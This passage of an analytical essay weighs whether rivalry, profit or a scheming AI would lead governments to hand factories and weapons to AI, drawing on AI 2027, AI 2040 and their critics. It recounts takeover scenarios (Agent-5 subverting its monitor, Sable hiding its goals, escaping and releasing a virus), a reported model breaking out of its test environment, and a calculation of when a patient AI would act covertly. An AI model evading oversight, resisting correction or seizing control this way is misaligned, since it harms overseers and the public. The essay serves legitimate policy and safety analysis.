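An emergency can also strengthen the people who want to stop, depending on which danger people consider the emergency. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team had run about 100 war games, and that quite often America and China suddenly agreed to shut down their AI, though usually too late, after a superintelligence had already gone rogue. He also noted that the Trump administration had opposed all AI regulation, then quickly changed course and ordered a halt to the deployment of Anthropic's model Claude because it feared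 that people could get around its safeguards.

### The security dilemma

Rivalry can cause an arms race even if neither country wants to attack. One state's steps to protect itself make another less secure, so both arm. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier and the weapons look the same.

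The build-up in AI 2027 is close to that situation. Drones that can destroy every enemy submarine at once give an advantage to whoever strikes first. A robot factory can make tractors, interceptors or attack drones, so a foreign observer can't infer much from its existence. Even interceptors are ambiguous, because a country that can shoot down missiles is safer from retaliation if it attacks.

The theory fits less well when one side wants to win. Beijing is right to be afraid in the slowdown ending, because America turns down a deal and the Chinese government eventually falls. Reassurance can help when both governments are frightened and would rather be safe, but it does little for a government whose rival plans to defeat it.

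### A simple model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with two equations. If x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains each country. The constants g and h represent grievances and ambitions that would remain even if the other country disarmed. The arms race settles at a stable level only if ab > kl, meaning that the restraint from cost outweighs the countries' reactions to each other.

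As an illustration that doesn't come from AI 2027, suppose that a = b = 1, k = l = 0.8 and g = h = 1. Both countries then settle at 5, where each adds 4 in reaction to its rival and 1 because of its grievances, and cost removes 5.

Suppose each government learns about its rival's arsenal from an AI adviser, and an adviser may overstate it by 30%. A government whose adviser does this reacts to its rival's real arsenal with a strength of 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04.

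| Advisers' reports | First country's level | Second country's level |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first country's adviser overstates by 30% | about 12 | about 11 |
| Both overstate by 30% | no stable level | no stable level |

When only one adviser exaggerates, the other country's arsenal still more than doubles, even though its own adviser is honest, because that country is reacting to a real build-up. When both exaggerate, kl is about 1.08, which is more than ab, and both arsenals grow without limit. Two advisers could cause this by overstating by 25% each, while one acting alone would have to overstate by about 56%.

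Cheap weapons could have the same effect as dishonest advisers. If robot factories reduced the restraint from cost in both countries from 1 to 0.8, ab would no longer exceed kl, and there would be no stable level even if every report was accurate.

The results depend heavily on the numbers, and these ones start fairly close to the point of instability. If k and l were 0.5, both countries would settle at 2, and a 30% exaggeration on both sides would only raise that to about 2.9. The model also has more general weaknesses:

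- Its governments react automatically and never plan ahead or negotiate. Richardson himself said that it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".
- It has no limit on budgets or materials, so an arms race with no stable level continues forever.
- It treats all arms as one quantity, which hides the difference between attack and defence that matters so much to Jervis.
- Researchers who fitted equations like these to American and Soviet military spending often struggled to find a clear reaction by either country to the other, and domestic politics seemed to explain a good deal.

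The model also doesn't include who controls the weapons. It can show how exaggerated warnings might produce far more of them, but whether a country has an arsenal of 5 or 12, either humans or an AI could command it.

### What rivalry explains best

Rivalry explains the speed of the handover better than it explains the other three parts, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and Christiano agree most clearly on this point.

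Rivalry with China explains the waived rules less completely. Astral Codex Ten doesn't mention China when it explains why governments would create special economic zones. Alexander calls the zones a natural solution when superintelligences suddenly exist in a world whose economy hasn't changed. Governments could give the superintelligences some land, perhaps a desert, and let them cover it with factories.

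Rivalry is a weaker explanation for why governments would put AI in command of their weapons than for the rest of the handover. It gives them a reason to let AI control weapons in battles too fast for people, and Kokotajlo thinks they might remove generals from decisions even in peacetime, to be ready for a war. But a government that fears conquest also has good reason to fear an army that might not obey it. It would have to believe that its AI was loyal before giving up the ability to stop its own weapons, and fear of China doesn't provide evidence of that loyalty.

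## The view that profit, or an AI acting without permission, would be enough

AI might end up running the factories even if the United States and China were not rivals. Some people think companies would automate because it is profitable, and governments would let them. Others think a superintelligence could get the factories it wanted without anyone's consent. The arguments are independent and call for different precautions, because a law that restrains companies does little to stop an AI that has escaped from them.

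### Companies that automate to keep up

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described the economic route in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story of the "production web", competing firms automate until nobody can stop the result:

1. Software companies sell AI "management assistants", which study a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff.
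2. Firms that automate more of their decisions make deals faster. Their competitors copy them or lose business, and automation reaches senior management.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other. With manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a web that needs nothing from outside.
4. AI takes over the engineering too, including improvements to the management software. The last human workers retire on generous terms.
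5. Banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail.
6. People eventually realise that the firms are not serving them. By then the factories are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. The firms slowly use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In this story, each board makes a sensible choice about its own company, and if one refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers. Nobody decides to hand over the economy. Critch argues that replacing any of the participants would barely change the outcome.

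The pressure on these firms resembles the pressure on governments in an arms race, but firms in one country are subject to the same government. A law limiting automated management would bind every American company, so none would lose business to another by obeying it. For the production web to arise, there must therefore be some reason the government doesn't pass such a law. Critch points out that the goods are cheap and plentiful, and that harm under American competition law mostly means harm to consumers, so it would be hard to prove in court. That may explain why judges don't act, but it is a weaker explanation for Congress, which can change the law and would be hearing from voters who had lost their jobs.

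### Why a government might stop caring

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues offer a better explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people to work, think, fight and pay taxes, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably content even where nobody votes.

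AI that does the same work more cheaply removes that reason. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies begins to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because its income doesn't depend on them. If it also automates its police and army, it no longer has to worry that officers and soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. As people earn less, they also have less influence as consumers over what companies make.

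These losses make each other worse. Companies that grow rich from automation can buy political influence and use it to weaken the rules on automation. Culture increasingly produced by AI may then make the arrangement seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI plotting against them. Kokotajlo, who has a similar worry, told 80,000 Hours that governments would have less reason to care about citizens who were "just mouths to feed".

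But this would take time. In AI 2027, the special economic zones appear within months of superintelligence, when most people still vote and many still pay taxes. Gradual disempowerment therefore explains why nobody closes the zones in 2029 better than it explains why governments open them in 2028. It also relies partly on rivalry, since Kulveit and colleagues count competition between states among the pressures to automate.

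### A deal with China, and robot factories anyway

The best available test of the economic argument is AI 2040, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Four of its six authors also wrote AI 2027. The AI Futures Project recommends the policies in the scenario, including a deal between the United States and China, and predicts their effects. The scenario's account of the robot economy after the deal is therefore partly a forecast of what people would do without an all-out race.

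In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the deal comes in 2029, when an American president convinced that AI is getting out of control proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing and would welcome an enforced tie. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to datacenters that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. The two countries then raise the permitted level of AI ability together. They pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

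Neither government now has to build robot factories quickly for fear that the other has a superintelligence in a secret datacenter, but the factories still go up. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. 80,000 Hours puts the scenario's growth rate at about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

#### Zones and caps

AI 2040 also has special economic zones, but they serve almost the opposite purpose from the zones in AI 2027, where the government waives its rules. In AI 2040, AI-run industry may operate only inside the zones, and all the countries in the deal monitor them much as they monitor the datacenters.

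*Introducing Plan A* gives two main reasons for confining growth in this way. Someone could use technology developed to cure cancer to make a biological weapon, and inspectors might catch this. Unequal growth could also start another arms race. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The zones also keep enormous factories away from people's homes.

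The countries also let production of robots and computing hardware grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American caps are 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Anyone who wants a robot needs a permit, which costs around $200,000. Governments auction the permits and use the money for a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to everyone, as *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains.

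By most standards this is a very loose cap. Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, while the robot economy in AI 2027's race ending would take about a year to double if it had to supply itself. The comparison is rough because production can grow faster than a whole economy, especially at first. 80,000 Hours describes the cap as one doubling a year, which may refer to growth of the whole economy.

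The price of a permit is better evidence of motives than the cap is. It is what a buyer would pay, beyond the cost of the robot itself, for the right to own one more. If the cap counts all robots in use and was a quarter as large the year before, 60 million permits would be new in 2032. At $200,000 each, they would cost $12 trillion, about two-fifths of American GDP in 2025. Buyers would pay that much only if they expected the robots to earn it back. So in AI 2040, profit alone would lead companies to fill far more factories with robots than the treaty allows.

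That conclusion depends on the team's economic model, which Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist, doubts. He does not expect the economy to grow by 50% in 2032. He thinks the team moves too quickly from AIs that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace nearly all workers. The team replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it had defended its growth forecasts at length and that he hadn't engaged with the reasons. If Krier is right, permits would be cheap because few people would want them. Robot factories would spread slowly even without a cap, and far fewer of them would be available to supply the arms race in AI 2027.

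#### Enforcing the caps

The countries can detect cheating by inspecting the zones, but to deter it, each needs a way to punish the other without starting a war. AI 2040 proposes putting new datacenters where the rival could easily seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own machines to keep them from being captured, according to the passages quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. AI 2040 calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The scenario also provides for bombing the robots or having them destroy themselves, since a large robot workforce could quickly rebuild the chip factories.

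Negotiating the robot caps might be harder than enforcing them, because no formula is obviously fair. China already leads in industrial and humanoid robots, so caps based on what each country has now would preserve its lead, while equal caps would remove it. Equal caps per person would allow China about four times as many robots as America, because of its larger population. Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as a robot, such as whether to include a self-driving lorry or an automated lathe. In America, one party might want low caps to protect jobs while the other wanted high ones to create wealth.

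The caps might also extend beyond the zones. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander notes that if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, governments might have to cap ordinary chips or have them redesigned so they can't train AI.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, raises a more basic problem, which is that the deal has no agreed way to settle disputes. When a Chinese company makes a promising but dangerous discovery in the scenario, the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without better rules than that. China might also see no need for a deal. America leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation, robots and much else.

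The team replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than none, and that it would gladly adopt a better one. If China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but America would have more. This answer is fair for AI models but less convincing for robots, since the country ahead in robotics would be asked to accept limits on its strongest industry.

80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's authors put the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%. The scenario can still be useful as a test, even if governments are unlikely to sign. If they did sign, and companies still wanted tens of millions of robots, the race could not explain that demand, because the treaty would have stopped the race.

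### Which parts of the handover need a race

Of the four things the handover combines, building the factories seems to depend least on rivalry. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also predicts huge incentives for robot factories that build more robot factories. Cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and let everyone live as comfortably as the very rich do now. Rival states would also want new weapons, but people would have plenty of other reasons to build the factories.

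A treaty would have more effect on speed. In the race ending, the zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. AI 2040's deal caps America at 80 million robots in 2032. The treaty delays the robot economy by a few years at most, but it delays superintelligence by ten years, so for most of that time the AIs running the factories are much less capable than Agent-5.

The rules change most. With a deal, both countries can adopt strict rules because neither falls behind by obeying them. This supports the view that rivalry is why governments waive the rules in AI 2027, but only weakly, because the authors are recommending strict rules, not predicting them. Their predictions about industry are evidence against that view. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, expects governments to face "tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure from industry".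 Companies that would pay $200,000 for a permit would also pay lobbyists to get the cap raised.

In AI 2040, people give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons without an arms race forcing them to. They do this around 2040, once they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, to prevent wars and coups. Human leaders keep making ordinary policy, but if one of them tried to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI would refuse. A government that trusted its AI could therefore put it in command for the sake of peace. In AI 2027, governments take a similar step about 12 years earlier, without the research that might justify such trust.

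The two countries still distrust each other in AI 2040, and the threat of destruction keeps their deal in place. The scenario therefore shows what the team expects when governments can enforce restraint, not what would happen if they had no reason to fear each other. Most of the people who wrote it also wrote AI 2027, so it is no more independent as evidence than that scenario's second ending.

It also suggests that the pursuit of profit can lead to rivalry. In Alexander's figures, the American and Chinese economies grow at different rates for peaceful reasons until one is large enough to crush the other. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a related objection to the plan. He calls the computing power that accumulates under the deal "dry tinder" because companies could use it for AI research if the deal failed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a renewed race might begin with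 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as the old one, so he wants the new datacenters destroyed if the deal collapses. Without that requirement, a treaty that let companies build for profit could make a later arms race worse than the one it had prevented.

### Racing without China

Even if China dropped out of the race, American companies would still compete with each other. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's domestic competitors are so close behind that it would lose the lead if it paused for a year. The AI Futures Project begins AI 2040 with companies racing, and doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. In its response to Krier, the team says that without regulation, companies will choose "what the market wants" over the safer path.

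The team expects the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly, and to persuade themselves that some other strategy that lets them keep gaining power would be better for America and humanity. Like OpenBrain, they could appeal to fear of China even if their motive was profit.

Some of the emphasis on China may also reflect how people in Washington talk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports that Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan as the team wrote it, challenged its framing as a race with China and expected other disruptions. Larsen answered that people already think in terms of a race, especially in Washington, and that a scenario has to acknowledge this. Mowshowitz dislikes the framing but agrees that omitting it would make the plan seem unrealistic.

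A race between American companies would be easier to stop, because Congress could stop it without China's agreement. Kokotajlo now favours something close to this, and told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. Larsen wants someone to write a full scenario of this kind, in which other countries might follow without a treaty.

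If Kokotajlo is right, the American government has more room for caution than the argument from rivalry implies. But his reasoning applies better to AI models, which others can copy or learn from, than to factories. China can build robots without American help, and an American law limiting robot production wouldn't slow China down.

### An AI that doesn't ask

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not think a superintelligence would need companies or governments to share its goals. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it overnight on a vast number of chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form that people can't read. It realises that its goals differ from Galvanic's and that further training could change them, so it shapes its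 work to keep its goals intact.

Galvanic then rents out copies of Sable to other businesses. The copies cooperate in secret and get Sable running on computers Galvanic doesn't control. Sable steals money, hacks other systems and recruits people, many of whom don't know who they are working for. Like Agent-5, it still needs people to keep its hardware running, so it can't just kill them.

Instead, Sable arranges the release of a virus that gives huge numbers of people cancer. Survivors need AI to design their treatments and robots to do the work of those who have died, so they supply more chips and factories for both. Once the machines can maintain themselves, Sable no longer needs people, who die out as it uses the Earth's resources for its own goals.

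Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration. They are confident about the ending but say the real events leading to it would be different. They argue that an AI far more capable than people would find some way to win, much as a strong chess program beats an amateur who can't foresee its moves. If they are right, peace with China is of limited help, because the danger comes from building the AI at all. Soares takes this view of Plan A in remarks that *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes. He doubts that the plan would work as written, because people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks its best chance is to produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

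The early steps of the story have become easier to believe. In 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo described the incident to 80,000 Hours as several known abilities coming together in one real event. But the incident only shows that an AI can get into computers without permission. Mines, power stations and chip plants take years and thousands of workers to build, and those workers might notice what they were building.

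Sable gets around this by making people want the factories. It escapes and spreads the virus without anyone's consent, but people willingly build much of what it needs because they are desperate for treatment and short of workers. An epidemic gives people as urgent a reason to hand things over as a rival's missiles would, so the story is better evidence that an AI could succeed without an arms race than that it could succeed without permission.

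### Why an AI might prefer to ask

In AI 2027, Agent-5 puts off a coup because people could probably still shut it down. Secret construction carries a similar risk, because if investigators found a hidden robot factory or an escaped copy of Agent-5, the government might shut down every copy it could reach. With permission, Agent-5 gets trillions of dollars from investors, willing workers and an army to guard its factories.

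Suppose a secret plan had an 80% chance of succeeding within one year, and asking openly had a 95% chance of succeeding within three. An AI as patient as Agent-5 would ask. It would act in secret only if it expected officials to refuse or thought it was running out of time. Agent-5 faces neither problem, since officials almost always accept its recommendations.

Competition between companies could change that calculation. An AI can safely wait only if nobody builds a stronger one with different goals in the meantime, which is possible when several American companies are a few months apart. In AI 2027, Agent-5 reaches an understanding with DeepCent-2. In a country with five or six leading AI companies, an AI might have to bargain with several others, including some not yet built, so acting early could look safer than waiting.

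Competition between companies would also give an AI a way to persuade people. It could warn a company's directors that another firm was about to take their market, and they might approve robot factories on the company's own land. But only a government could waive planning laws across a region or put the AI in command of an army, and without the rivalry with China, the AI would need another reason for the government to agree.

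## The view that governments would not hand over control this way

Several critics doubt that governments would hand over their factories and weapons in the way AI 2027 describes, even though fear of China, the prospect of profit or a persuasive AI could each give them a reason to. Some think large institutions change far too slowly. Others expect a government with a dangerous rival to be especially wary of weapons it can't fully trust, or think there is much less of a race than the scenario depicts.

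### Institutions that change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known alternative to AI 2027, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), twelve days after it appeared. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do it. They distinguish three steps, which are inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use the products, and they argue that different things limit how fast each step can go. When Agent-4 makes a year of research progress in a week, it speeds up invention but not necessarily the other two steps.

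Much of their evidence comes from uses of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. These simpler models are easier to test. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could expand road tests.

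Robot factories and autonomous weapons are also hard to simulate and dangerous when they fail. On this view, the armed forces would spend years testing Agent-5's designs even if the designs were excellent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, the government in AI 2027 could still hand over control, because its officials think accepting Agent-5's weapons is in their interest. According to the scenario's appendix on persuasion, the AI needs only the skill of a good lobbyist.

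Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with supervising AI becoming a growing part of many jobs. They would rather audit systems before use and monitor them for unexpected behaviour, so that people step in when needed, than have a person approve every action. They think requiring approval for every action usually ends with the person approving everything automatically, or with a competitor winning by using something less safe. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

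This view directly contradicts AI 2027, where Agent-5 subverts the system that monitors it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, and notes that a mediocre control system helps people survive in the slowdown ending. But it compares relying on control methods against a superintelligence to relying on ordinary web encryption against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have good computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

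By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were emphasising the speed of AI progress more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its abilities grow. They criticise people, including some of the AI industry's harshest critics, who assume that a superintelligence would simply overcome these human and organisational obstacles.

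They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If slow clinical trials prevent AI from curing diseases, for instance, they ask whether drug testing could safely be made faster. The special economic zones in AI 2027 exist to remove such obstacles. A three-year permit process delays a factory only while the government requires the permit. Slow institutions are therefore good evidence that the handover wouldn't happen by default, but weaker evidence about what a frightened president would do with emergency powers.

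### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis detector. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The scenario in AI 2027 depends mainly on AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces adopting AI quickly. The Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, over a year earlier than it does in the scenario.

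Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers can learn little from such figures about how people use AI. Doctors' use, for example, includes turning dictated notes into text. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

This is a fair objection to the statistics, and it applies to officials too. A general who asks an AI to summarise a report hasn't given it command of anything. But Agent-5 begins as an adviser, and people who have come to depend on its advice later give it control of weapons. Casual use of AI could therefore matter even if it changes little at first. The AI Futures Project concedes that there are more barriers in industry, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories, though it expects AI to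 help overcome them.

#### Military users

A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the armed forces lack many of the constraints they describe. The two writers acknowledge this by setting military AI aside as a special case in their essay. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, examines this exception in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), which compares the armed forces with hospitals and businesses.

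Doctors tend to wait before relying on an unproven tool because they may be liable for the harm, whereas commanders have to prepare for the worst that an enemy might do, and even a small advantage in speed or precision may be worth a good deal to them. The Pentagon's AI strategy calls adoption a race in which "speed wins". When a military system fails, the harm falls largely on taxpayers, soldiers and civilians rather than on the office that bought it. The failure may also stay secret, because outsiders rarely see the records they would need to judge a targeting system. Civilian failures are easier to detect and challenge, since judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal case and rejected job applicants can sue over a biased hiring tool.

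Sullivan's argument makes a rapid military handover easier to believe, but it doesn't fully support the handover in AI 2027. His examples show armed forces using AI, and a commander who uses AI to choose targets faster can still switch it off. He also says much less about factories, which would mostly face civilian rules unless the government waived them.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction about nuclear technology. There was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power, because people living near a power station bore the risk of accidents and often opposed it. If AI follows that pattern, local opposition could slow the robot factories even while the weapons programmes advanced quickly. AI 2027's zones might avoid some of this opposition by offering workers high pay and a share of the profits.

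#### The disagreement about superintelligence

The two groups disagree less about governments than they first appear to. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), both discuss "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. They doubt this will happen, because they think such an AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They also say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI succeeds in improving itself.

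The handover in AI 2027 comes after superintelligence has arrived. Much of the normal-technology argument is about whether the world would ever reach that point, and hospitals' slow adoption of AI in the 2010s offers little reassurance to someone who believes it would. But the argument that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI still applies. However well a superintelligence redesigns itself, it still needs land, minerals, electricity and human approval.

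Both groups also agree that current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making. The AI 2027 group adds that handing over important decisions might make sense once researchers have rigorously shown an AI to be aligned or adequately controlled. These recommendations don't show what a government would do, but an official who refused to give control to an unproven AI would have support from experts who expect very different long-term futures.

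### Why a rival might make governments careful

A government can lose a war because its weapons fail when needed, not just because they are too weak. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the rush to adopt AI weakens long-established safety engineering, by whose standards many AI systems would be too unsafe and insecure for military use. Armed forces that skip those checks endanger their own personnel as well as civilians, and errors by AI in critical infrastructure could also damage the country's international position. By this reasoning, fear of China should lead generals to want more testing.

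Paul Scharre worries about the same failures but expects fear to have the opposite effect. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he warns that belief in an arms race, which he considers mistaken, could lead countries to cut corners on testing and deploy systems that cause accidents and unintended escalation. Careful armies might well do better, but a frightened army won't necessarily be careful, so the view that governments would not hand over control this way is partly an argument about what they ought to do.

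A small calculation shows when rivalry should encourage caution. Suppose a government gains B if an AI commander works and loses C if it fails or turns out to be disloyal, which has probability p. Using the AI is worthwhile only if:

p < B / (B + C)

If B, the benefit of success, is 1 and C, the harm from failure, is 4, the government should accept a risk of failure of up to 20%. A dangerous rival raises both numbers, because the AI commander's performance could decide a war. If B rises to 3 and C to 8, the acceptable risk rises to about 27%. If B rises to 2 and C to 16, it falls to about 11%. Rivalry makes a rational government more careful only when it raises the harm from failure by a larger proportion than the benefit of success.

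Governments are most likely to refuse to hand over control when the AI might help the enemy. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 betrays China to an American AI in return for very little. For Beijing, a treacherous AI is far worse than one that breaks down, and a Chinese government that suspected treachery would have strong reasons to keep the AI away from the army.

But this caution depends on the government suspecting the AI. Officials act on their own estimate of p, and in the race ending Agent-5 has spent months lowering that estimate. Such caution would work much better against an AI that makes visible mistakes than against one that behaves perfectly until it has an army.

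#### Stability between great powers

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* calls it extremely unrealistic that the Oversight Committee is "jubilant" when Agent-5 offers a decisive victory over China, and that the President in the slowdown ending gambles that he can make a deal before a war turns nuclear. More generally, the reviewer predicts that great powers would care about strategic stability, meaning a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first. Anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence would frighten both powers, including the one ahead, since its rival might act while it still could. Each would want to verify the other's abilities and have its own verified.

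The AI Futures Project's war games only partly support this view, because the players usually wanted an agreement but didn't trust each other to keep one. The reviewer concedes that even a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage might start an arms race.

The reviewer finds AI 2027 less frightening because its disasters depend on irresponsible leaders. He would worry more if everyone had behaved defensibly and things had still gone wrong. But he admits that he finds it hard to say what a responsible leader should do, and that responsible and irresponsible choices can look much alike from a distance. Approving the weapons in 2028 might be one of those choices, since an official with a credible report of a Chinese first-strike programme and an AI that had never visibly failed could defend it to most of his colleagues.

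#### Keeping a human in charge

A cautious government might accept Agent-5's help but require officers to approve its decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that such a rule can create a false sense of security, because the officers may not be able to judge what the machine recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about people who approve every decision.

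An AI could therefore end up making a government's decisions even if critics are right that no president would formally put one in command. By mid-2028 in the race ending, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always give it.

Scharre expects the pressure for speed to push people out of military decisions eventually. He told Rodriguez that war is moving towards a "battlefield singularity", where it becomes too fast for people to follow, and that competition might force armed forces to let machines take control. But he thinks this will take decades. He disagrees with the AI 2027 team mostly about timing, which matters because an army that gives up control over 30 years has many chances to discover a disloyal AI.

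### What China's leaders want

If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, American officials have less reason to hurry. There is good evidence that Beijing cares more about using AI across the economy. Campbell (2026), in *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, contrasts Washington's talk of a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI with China's AI+ Initiative, a plan announced in August 2025 to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. Robin Li, who runs the Chinese technology company Baidu, told Campbell that he doesn't think much about human-level AI. Baidu trains its models to solve problems in its own products, and he doubts that anyone should try to build one extremely intelligent AI for everybody.

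Campbell's article also includes evidence to the contrary. Zhu Song-chun, who once ran an AI research centre in Los Angeles, leads a state-sponsored institute in Beijing where 300 researchers are working towards human-level AI. Baidu plans to build a computing system that can support millions of its own chips by 2030. A former Chinese officer said that AI is a prominent part of the country's military strategy, and a parade in September 2025 included AI-enabled weapons and lasers for shooting down drone swarms.

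These facts don't show a national race to superintelligence. Zhu expects human-level AI to spread through industry gradually, not after a sudden breakthrough, and his approach differs from the large language models that AI 2027 extrapolates. One institute with 300 people is also far from the merged national project in the scenario. The AI Futures Project has seen no sign of such a project. China's leaders seem to want several things from AI, and the public evidence suggests that industrial use is the main one. That evidence doesn't rule out a secret project, or a change of plan if American companies came close to superintelligence.

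For the handover, though, China's industrial plans may be as important as its interest in superintelligence. Putting ordinary AI into most of a country's factories makes it easier for a better AI to run them later. China might end up with an economy managed by machines without ever aiming for superintelligence, and its support for robot makers would make that more likely. So the evidence that China isn't racing weakens AI 2027's account of 2027, when both governments are desperate to have the best model, more than its account of AI taking over the factories.

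Americans' beliefs also matter, as they did with the supposed missile gap. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that talk of a race with China was mostly about developing models, and that they hadn't seen a similar rush to adopt AI carelessly. Sullivan's article suggests that by 2026 this was no longer true of the American armed forces.

### Whether AI 2027 strengthens the race

Some critics think AI 2027 encourages Americans to believe in a race with China. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that it makes frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and buries its critical assumptions and the points where people could act. She thinks this makes the outcomes "more likely to come to pass". Inference Magazine quotes her with approval and adds that stories in which a country must beat its rival make bad outcomes more likely.

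The blogger SE Gyges complains more specifically that readers take AI 2027 as a warning about China. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, and only the American one is ever aligned, so in the story making AI safe is nearly the same as making sure that America wins. Gyges points to Vice President JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

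The interview is weak evidence that AI 2027 influenced Vance. Replying to Gyges, one reader noted that American policymakers had been preoccupied with competing with China for over a decade, so Vance would probably have raised it anyway. The reader thought it more surprising that he didn't reject a pause outright. Kokotajlo and colleagues deny that they were trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and say they hope the events they describe don't happen.

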